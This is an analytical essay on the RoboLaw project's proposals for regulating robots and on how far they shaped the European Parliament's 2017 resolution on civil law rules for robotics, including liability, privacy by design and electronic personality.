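Many people dislike the idea of robots that nurse patients or drive cars, but governments may want both for safety or cost. Regulators can respect this dislike or try to change it. The authors trace some of it to fiction. They contrast Western fears of Frankenstein's monster with a Japanese fondness for robots, which they attribute to Shinto beliefs about spirits in objects. They support this contrast with little more than a magazine article and a workshop paper.

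The paper's discussion of human autonomy is more useful, because it shows that the same robot can both reduce and increase a person's freedom. A care robot that switches off a forgotten cooker overrides its user's choice. If it also locks the front door to keep a confused person from wandering off, it comes close to imprisoning them. But a person may feel safe enough to go out more if a robot watches them day and night. Driverless cars likewise take away the pleasure of driving from people who love it, but give blind and elderly people mobility they lacked.

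The 2017 paper recommends finding out what matters to the people affected before designing or regulating a machine. Its example is a smart home for a man with dementia, where the cooker and taps turned off automatically if he left them running. He could override the system, so he was safer without losing control.

This is good advice for designers, but it doesn't resolve the regulator's dilemma. The authors would let regulators change public attitudes that come from "confused debates", without explaining how to tell a confused objection from a considered one. This matters because a government that favours driverless cars has an incentive to treat its critics as confused.

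### Code: effective rules that people may not accept

Techno-regulation means building a rule into a technology so that breaking it is hard or impossible. A tall metro turnstile enforces the duty to buy a ticket far better than a sign does. The dilemma is that an effective rule may lack legitimacy. Film companies, for instance, built region codes into DVDs and players to divide the market, without asking buyers. Users may also have no way to know the rules. The authors expect robots to come without a full list of what they allow, so owners will have to find out by trial and error.

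The legal scholar Roger Brownsword raises a deeper objection. He argues that moral behaviour means doing the right thing for the right reason, and that people who cannot do wrong get no chance to choose and may eventually forget that there was a rule.

The paper's main example is privacy. A care robot has cameras and other sensors, and may send what it records to computers elsewhere. Designers can program the robot to blur faces or delete images after use, but other legal duties are much harder to program. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. It is unclear whether a patient must consent every time the robot hands over a pill or only once, whether visitors should consent too, and whether a patient with dementia can consent at all.

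Koops and Leenes had studied this problem in a 2014 article on the duty of "privacy by design" in the draft GDPR. They concluded that legislators should not read the duty as requiring data protection law to be turned into software, and that it may be more productive to foster the right attitude among the people who build and run the systems. Much of the law consists of open standards, which are hard to reduce to fixed rules. A robot can delete every video after a day, but whether it needs to film a bathroom to detect falls depends on the patient, the risk and the alternatives. Their objection is weaker against a machine that can interpret a standard case by case than against fixed rules.

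The final GDPR kept the duty, in Article 25. Bygrave, in *Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2017), found that it was unclear about methods, was poorly communicated to engineers and offered too few incentives. Koops still treated the matter as open. According to NIAS's *Privacy by Design*, in a fellowship that began in September 2016 he asked whether legal concepts such as proportionality could be connected with design concepts such as default settings.

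Tamò-Larrieux, Mayer and Zihlmann, in *Not Hardcoding but Softcoding Data Protection* (2021), proposed keeping the rules and thresholds separate from the rest of the program, so that users can inspect, contest and change them. This addresses the worry about invisible rules, but it is less suited to protecting third parties, since the owner of a care robot could switch off the blurring that protects visitors.

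### Can a machine follow the law?

In *Laws on Robots, Laws by Robots, Laws in Robots* (2015), Leenes and Lucivero separated rules that influence people from rules that govern the robot's own behaviour. A care robot that refuses to turn on the cooker imposes a rule on its user, while a car that stops at a red light follows a rule itself. Brownsword's objection applies much more to rules that influence people than to rules for the robot, which come from a legislature and bind a machine that has no moral freedom to lose. Leenes and Lucivero argued that robots in everyday life would have to comply with legal and social norms, including small ones such as not interrupting a mourning family in a hospital, and that designers and regulators should build this compliance in.

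The European Parliament's position seemed to conflict with this. In a draft report, its legal affairs committee wrote that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm humans and require it to obey them, must for now be directed at designers, producers and operators, because "those laws cannot be converted into machine code".

Leenes and colleagues found it unclear whether this referred only to Asimov's laws or to legal rules in general. They considered the wider claim untenable. Laws differ between countries and change over time, so robots must be able to handle changing rules. A car programmed always to drive on the right, for example, cannot enter the United Kingdom.

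The example shows why a car needs adaptable rules, but driving on the left is among the easiest rules to program, so it isn't evidence that a machine can apply a standard such as "do not cause harm". The draft also named Asimov's laws and printed them in a footnote, so the narrow reading is the natural one. On that reading, the authors' own doubts about open standards support Parliament. Sandberg agreed that nobody could program laws like Asimov's as people usually state them, but thought the draft overlooked that designers can build parts of the law into software.

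Prakken tested the idea on Dutch traffic law and partly disagreed with Leenes and Lucivero, who had warned that some conflicts between rules might have no established solution. He found that priority rules settle most of these conflicts. For example, drivers must not block a junction, but a police officer's order to stop on one takes priority. The harder problems were vague rules and recognising what is on the road. Dutch drivers must not cut across a funeral procession, so the car must be able to recognise one. Driving too cautiously can also break the law. Californian police stopped a Google car for holding up traffic at 24 miles an hour in a 35-mile zone.

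He compared three ways to make a car obey the law. Designers can verify in advance that it will never break a rule, give it the rules and let it reason about them, or train it on many examples. Advance verification fails when the surroundings are too unpredictable, and training doesn't guarantee that the car will obey. He argued that designers need a formal version of traffic law to check the car against, whichever method they choose.

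More recent work follows the second route. In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026), legal rules limit the actions that a robot's planning software may choose, which rules out illegal actions before the robot can take them. The researchers also added rules while the system was running and found that robots could adapt to them, as the car at the British border would need to do. Vague standards remain a separate problem because someone must decide what they require before they can serve as limits.

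### The Collingridge dilemma and the four remedies

All four means of regulation have a timing problem, which David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, regulators can still change it easily but don't know what effects it will have. Once they know, changing it is expensive or impossible. For example, by the time wide use has shown how safe automated cars are, companies, insurers and cities will have adapted to them.

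The authors recommend responsible research and innovation, in which engineers, ethicists, users and others examine a technology together while it is still in development. Constant reflection would replace a single decision on whether to intervene. This makes people more likely to notice problems early, but it cannot reveal what can only be learned once the technology is widely used. The authors acknowledge that powerful participants can shape the discussion to suit themselves, and they describe responsible innovation as an ideal that nobody fully attains.

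The 2017 paper says regulators should take their guiding values from **Europe's framework of fundamental rights**. They can use it to decide which robots to promote, which safeguards to require in the design and whether people need new rights. But a measure that protects one right may damage another, and the paper warns that governments, in their enthusiasm for technology, tend to let aims such as security override other values.

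**Soft law**, such as technical standards and codes of conduct, can apply across borders and change quickly. But to work in many legal systems, it must either stay very general or deal only with technical safety. Companies may comply only where it suits them, and the private bodies that write standards do not answer to voters. The 2017 paper therefore recommends soft law only as a supplement to rules that protect rights.

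The last remedy is **smart regulation**, in which lawmakers review rules regularly, let some expire on a fixed date and involve professional bodies and interest groups. The EU's revision of its rules on medical devices shows why the paper proposes this. The revision began in 2008, was still unfinished when the paper was written and had paid little attention to hackers who might attack implants. But industry may capture a process that is open to everybody, and rules achieve little without enforcement. Frequent revision also makes the law less certain, which returns regulators to the first dilemma.

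The authors think a careful mix of instruments can keep these weaknesses in check, but they give no method for choosing the mix. Because a technology is usually the wrong target for regulation, they end by proposing further research to find a concern common to all robots that regulators could target instead, as privacy law targets personal data.

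## How far did RoboLaw shape the European Parliament's 2017 resolution?

RoboLaw supplied some of the resolution's wording but not its main idea. Three passages in the resolution follow texts by RoboLaw's members so closely that coincidence is very unlikely, and all three were in the first draft. But Parliament treated a robot's autonomy as the reason for new liability rules, an approach RoboLaw's members had advised against.

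### From the workshop to the vote

On 24 September 2014, two days after the partners released the Guidelines, Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs held a workshop on upcoming issues of EU law, with robotics as one of five topics. In their paper for the workshop, included in the collection by Heusel and colleagues, Bertolini and Palmerini presented the results of the four case studies to the committee. They urged the EU to act "without delay", warning that Europeans would otherwise end up with robots built to the standards of countries such as China and South Korea.

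On 20 January 2015 the committee set up a working group to draft civil law rules on robotics and artificial intelligence, which also included members of three other committees. The timing suggests that the workshop helped put robots on the agenda, though the committee did not give this as a reason. It later wrote that the working group had consulted experts "from very diverse backgrounds" and included their contributions in the text. It did not name the experts, so this does not show that RoboLaw's members took part.

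Mady Delvaux, a socialist member from Luxembourg, was responsible for drafting the committee's text as its rapporteur. Her draft, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), is dated 31 May 2016. The committee also commissioned a legal and ethical assessment of it from the French legal scholar Nathalie Nevejans. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016), she supported many of the proposals but firmly opposed legal personality for robots. Members of Parliament then proposed 926 amendments, according to Parltrack, a website that follows Parliament's work.

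Parliament debated the committee's final report on 15 February 2017 and adopted the resolution the next day. The vote was 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to Parliament's official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*. The resolution asked the Commission to propose legislation but was not itself a law. The Commission may refuse such a request if it gives reasons.

### The passages that match

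The table compares four passages from the European Parliament's adopted resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), with earlier RoboLaw texts. The resolution's lettered recitals give Parliament's reasons, and its numbered paragraphs contain Parliament's views and requests.

| Resolution | RoboLaw's wording | Parliament's wording | In the 2016 draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recital AD | CORDIS: robots are not themselves liable for "acts or omissions that cause damage to third parties" | Robots are not liable "per se" for "acts or omissions that cause damage to third parties" | Yes |
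| Paragraph 18 | CORDIS: "no legal provisions that specifically apply to robotics" | "no legal provisions that specifically apply to robotics" | Yes |
| Paragraph 33 | Heusel and colleagues: "minimal professional requirements that the surgeon must show" | "minimum professional requirements that a surgeon must meet" | Yes |
| Paragraph 1 | CORDIS: "not alive in the biological sense" | "absence of life in the biological sense" | No |

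The match on liability goes well beyond one phrase. RoboLaw's summary of the inventory says that makers, owners or users may be liable if the cause can be traced to them and they could have foreseen and avoided what the robot did. It adds that they may also be strictly liable, for example if the robot counts as a dangerous object or falls under product liability. Delvaux's draft makes the same points in the same order, with the same two examples. Parliament later removed the examples, so the draft is closer to RoboLaw than the resolution is.

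Paragraph 18 says that "existing legal regimes and doctrines" can readily apply to robots. The sentence comes from RoboLaw's discussion of patents and copyright, and Parliament also used it under the heading of intellectual property, so it does not contradict the recitals in which Parliament found existing liability rules inadequate. The draft also asked the Commission for criteria to decide when a work made by a robot is an "own intellectual creation", a question from the same RoboLaw discussion. Parliament replaced this with a request for a technologically neutral approach.

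Bertolini and Palmerini wanted training for surgeons to ensure "the highest degree of professional competence" and protect patients' health. Delvaux also called for this training and gave the same two reasons in nearly the same words. Parliament did not adopt Bertolini and Palmerini's more concrete proposal for a European certificate with a final examination.

RoboLaw did not copy from Parliament. Its final report gave 2015 as the expected publication date of the 2017 paper, so the report must be older than Delvaux's draft. Both could have drawn on a common source, since other people had written about the same problems. Bertolini and Palmerini cited a 2012 "Suggestion for a Green Paper on Legal Issues in Robotics" by another group, and some general ideas may have reached Parliament that way. But a common source would have to contain the same sequence of statements about liability and the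 same sentence about intellectual property. The passage on surgeons has a simpler explanation, since the committee had asked for Bertolini and Palmerini's paper and published it.

The phrase about life much more plausibly came from a common source. RoboLaw took its definition of a robot from Richards and Smart, who had already described robots as "not alive in the biological sense", and anyone in Parliament could have read them directly. The phrase is missing from the May 2016 draft but appears in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which the committee completed on 27 January. Between the two versions, members reworked the passages on definitions. For example, Therese Comodini Cachia, who followed the file for the centre-right group, proposed a recital asking for a flexible definition of robots, according to Parltrack's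 *Activities of Therese COMODINI CACHIA related to 2015/2103(INL)*.

The rest of Parliament's definition differs from RoboLaw's. A "smart robot" must have some physical form and acquire autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data. RoboLaw had included software without a body, and Bertolini and Palmerini had rejected autonomy as a defining feature. Nevejans pointed out that the draft contained rules for surgical robots such as the da Vinci system, even though they did not fit its definition of a smart autonomous robot because a surgeon operates them.

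Other similarities are looser. Like Bertolini and Palmerini, Parliament wanted robots to carry "black boxes", cited Article 4 of the UN disability convention in support of assistive technology, and feared that Europe would have to accept other countries' standards. The first two points were not in Delvaux's draft. All three ideas were common, so the similarities are weak evidence of influence.

### Why the resolution does not cite RoboLaw

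At least one legal commentary has called the resolution "based on" RoboLaw reports. The resolution's opening citations include a study by Parliament's own Scientific Foresight Unit on the ethics of "cyber-physical systems" (machines that combine software with physical parts), but they do not mention RoboLaw. The unit also helped draw up the charter annexed to the resolution. The charter contains codes of conduct for engineers and research ethics committees, and model licences for designers and users.

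The missing citation is not strong evidence against RoboLaw's influence. Parliament did not cite Nevejans's study either, although its own committee had commissioned it for this resolution.

The annex refers to an unnamed "European-wide research and development project dedicated to robotics and neuroscience". This was probably not RoboLaw, which had ended in 2014, because Parliament wanted the Commission to consult the project before making future decisions on liability.

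It is still an exaggeration to say that the resolution was "based on" RoboLaw. Many of its 68 paragraphs deal with subjects such as drones, employment and energy use, which RoboLaw's four case studies did not cover. Only a few passages closely match RoboLaw's work, and two of those only describe existing law.

### Autonomy, registration and a European agency

Delvaux wrote in her draft that greater autonomy made the ordinary rules on liability "insufficient". Bertolini and Palmerini had told the committee in 2014 that a machine's effects on society mattered more than its autonomy, an argument Leenes and colleagues later developed.

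Parliament softened this recital before the vote to state only that autonomy raises the question of whether the rules are sufficient. But it kept the stronger claim in recital AF that traditional rules "will not suffice" when a robot takes autonomous decisions, because they would not identify who must pay.

This is true of fault liability but not of strict liability. Suppose a delivery robot learns to take a shortcut across a cycle path and knocks someone over. If nobody could have foreseen this, the victim may be unable to show that anyone was careless. But if the law makes the owner strictly liable, the victim only has to find the owner. Nevejans added that product liability could cover some of the damage that learning robots cause, for instance if the maker gave too little warning of the dangers or the safety systems were deficient.

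Parliament also changed the draft's rules on liability. It removed Delvaux's proposal that other parties should bear less responsibility as a robot became more autonomous, which Sandberg had criticised, and stated instead that, at least for now, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". It also dropped the draft's general rule of strict liability and asked the Commission to choose between strict liability and a "risk management approach", which would hold liable whoever is best able to reduce the risk and deal with the consequences.

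Two other proposals had little basis in RoboLaw's work. The first was an EU register of advanced robots. The inventory had discussed registration only as a requirement for a robot to have legal personality. Parliament wanted certain categories of robot registered whatever their legal status, so that people could trace a machine and find out which fund would pay for damage it caused.

The second was a European agency for robotics and artificial intelligence. Bertolini and Palmerini had preferred strengthening the existing European bodies that write technical standards. Delvaux called for an agency, but Parliament asked the Commission only to consider one.

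### The case for electronic personality

The most controversial part of the resolution is paragraph 59(f), the last of six possible solutions to the problem of liability that Parliament asked the Commission to study. The first five dealt with compulsory insurance, compensation funds and limited liability. The sixth was to create a legal status "in the long run", so that at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. Parliament did not recommend this idea.

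The idea resembles the personality that RoboLaw had suggested for some care robots, which might earn fees and use them to pay for damage. Delvaux's draft similarly mentioned paying robots for their services, and said these payments could go into a compensation fund. Parliament later deleted this passage, but it suggests the drafters knew the RoboLaw proposal or a similar one.

Bertolini and Palmerini justified personality only as a practical way to limit the losses of the people behind a robot, whereas Delvaux linked it to autonomy. She asked in a recital whether robots should count as natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects.

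A care robot with this status could, for example, hold €50,000 paid in by its maker and owner. If it flooded a neighbour's flat and caused €30,000 of damage, the neighbour could claim the money from the robot without finding out whether the software, the owner's instructions or the robot's own learning was to blame. The maker and owner would know in advance how much they could lose. The robot might also become a party to contracts. Parliament did not ask for this, but it did want new rules for machines that choose their own contracting partners and negotiate terms, because it thought traditional contract rules could not apply to them.

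If the damage is €80,000, however, the neighbour is €30,000 short unless somebody else is also liable. The draft limited liability only for property damage, so people with other losses, such as injuries, could claim more than the fund contained. Somebody other than the robot would therefore have to pay in some of the most serious cases.

### The objections

Nevejans called electronic personality for robots "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate". A company can act in law only because people represent it. She argued that if a person also represents the robot, electronic personality is elaborate but achieves nothing. If nobody does, a robot without consciousness or a will of its own would have to act in law by itself, which she thought impossible for the foreseeable future.

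The first half of this argument is unconvincing. Every company has people behind it, but companies are useful because they limit what those people can lose. Bertolini and Palmerini wanted a robot's legal personality to do the same.

She also warned that a robot with rights might claim a right to life, dignity or pay, and that nobody would want to buy an agricultural robot that might demand leave. But a legislature can choose which rights a legal person has. Companies, for example, have no right to holidays. Her objection was fairer to the draft, which referred to "specific rights and obligations", than to the resolution, which mentioned only responsibility for damage.

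Her most persuasive objection was that insurance, perhaps combined with a compensation fund, would do more for victims. Parliament had listed both among its other options, along with limited liability for makers and owners who contribute to a fund. Limited liability could give them the main benefit of electronic personality without creating that legal status.

In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics published an open letter to the Commission against paragraph 59(f). They argued that Parliament had overestimated what robots could do and that science fiction had distorted its picture of them. They rejected legal personality modelled on human beings because it would give robots human rights, and personality modelled on companies because companies need people to represent and direct them. Nevejans was one of the letter's organisers, so it is not surprising that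 it resembles her study. The letter shows that many experts shared her view, but its argument about companies has the same weakness as hers.

Bertolini's functional approach lies between the two sides. He agrees with the critics that no robot deserves legal status because of what it is, but leaves open whether giving some robots legal status might be useful, as it is for companies. Parliament later stated, in an October 2020 resolution on liability for artificial intelligence, that it was not necessary to give such systems legal personality.

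### What the EU did next

In a speech at a seminar in Parliament, a Commission official welcomed the committee's report as timely, according to the European Commission's *The future of robotics and artificial intelligence in Europe* (2017). After the vote, the Commission sent Parliament a formal response, which Parltrack lists as SP(2017)310. But the Commission never proposed the directive on robotics that Parliament had requested, and turned instead to artificial intelligence in general.

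In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive alongside the new Product Liability Directive. It would have helped people who had to prove fault by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Fault liability for damage caused by robots therefore remains mostly a matter for national law, while the new Product Liability Directive covers claims against manufacturers.

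The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates safety and fundamental rights but does not give victims a right to compensation. It is the kind of general law RoboLaw had advised against for robots. However, its duties depend largely on what a system is for, which is closer to RoboLaw's approach than to Parliament's emphasis on autonomy. Providers must register many high-risk systems in an EU database. In July 2026 an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

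Bertolini continued to advise the Legal Affairs Committee. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2020), he developed a risk management approach, under which the party best placed to control a risk and insure against it should pay first. In a second study on the subject in 2025, he called for strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim.
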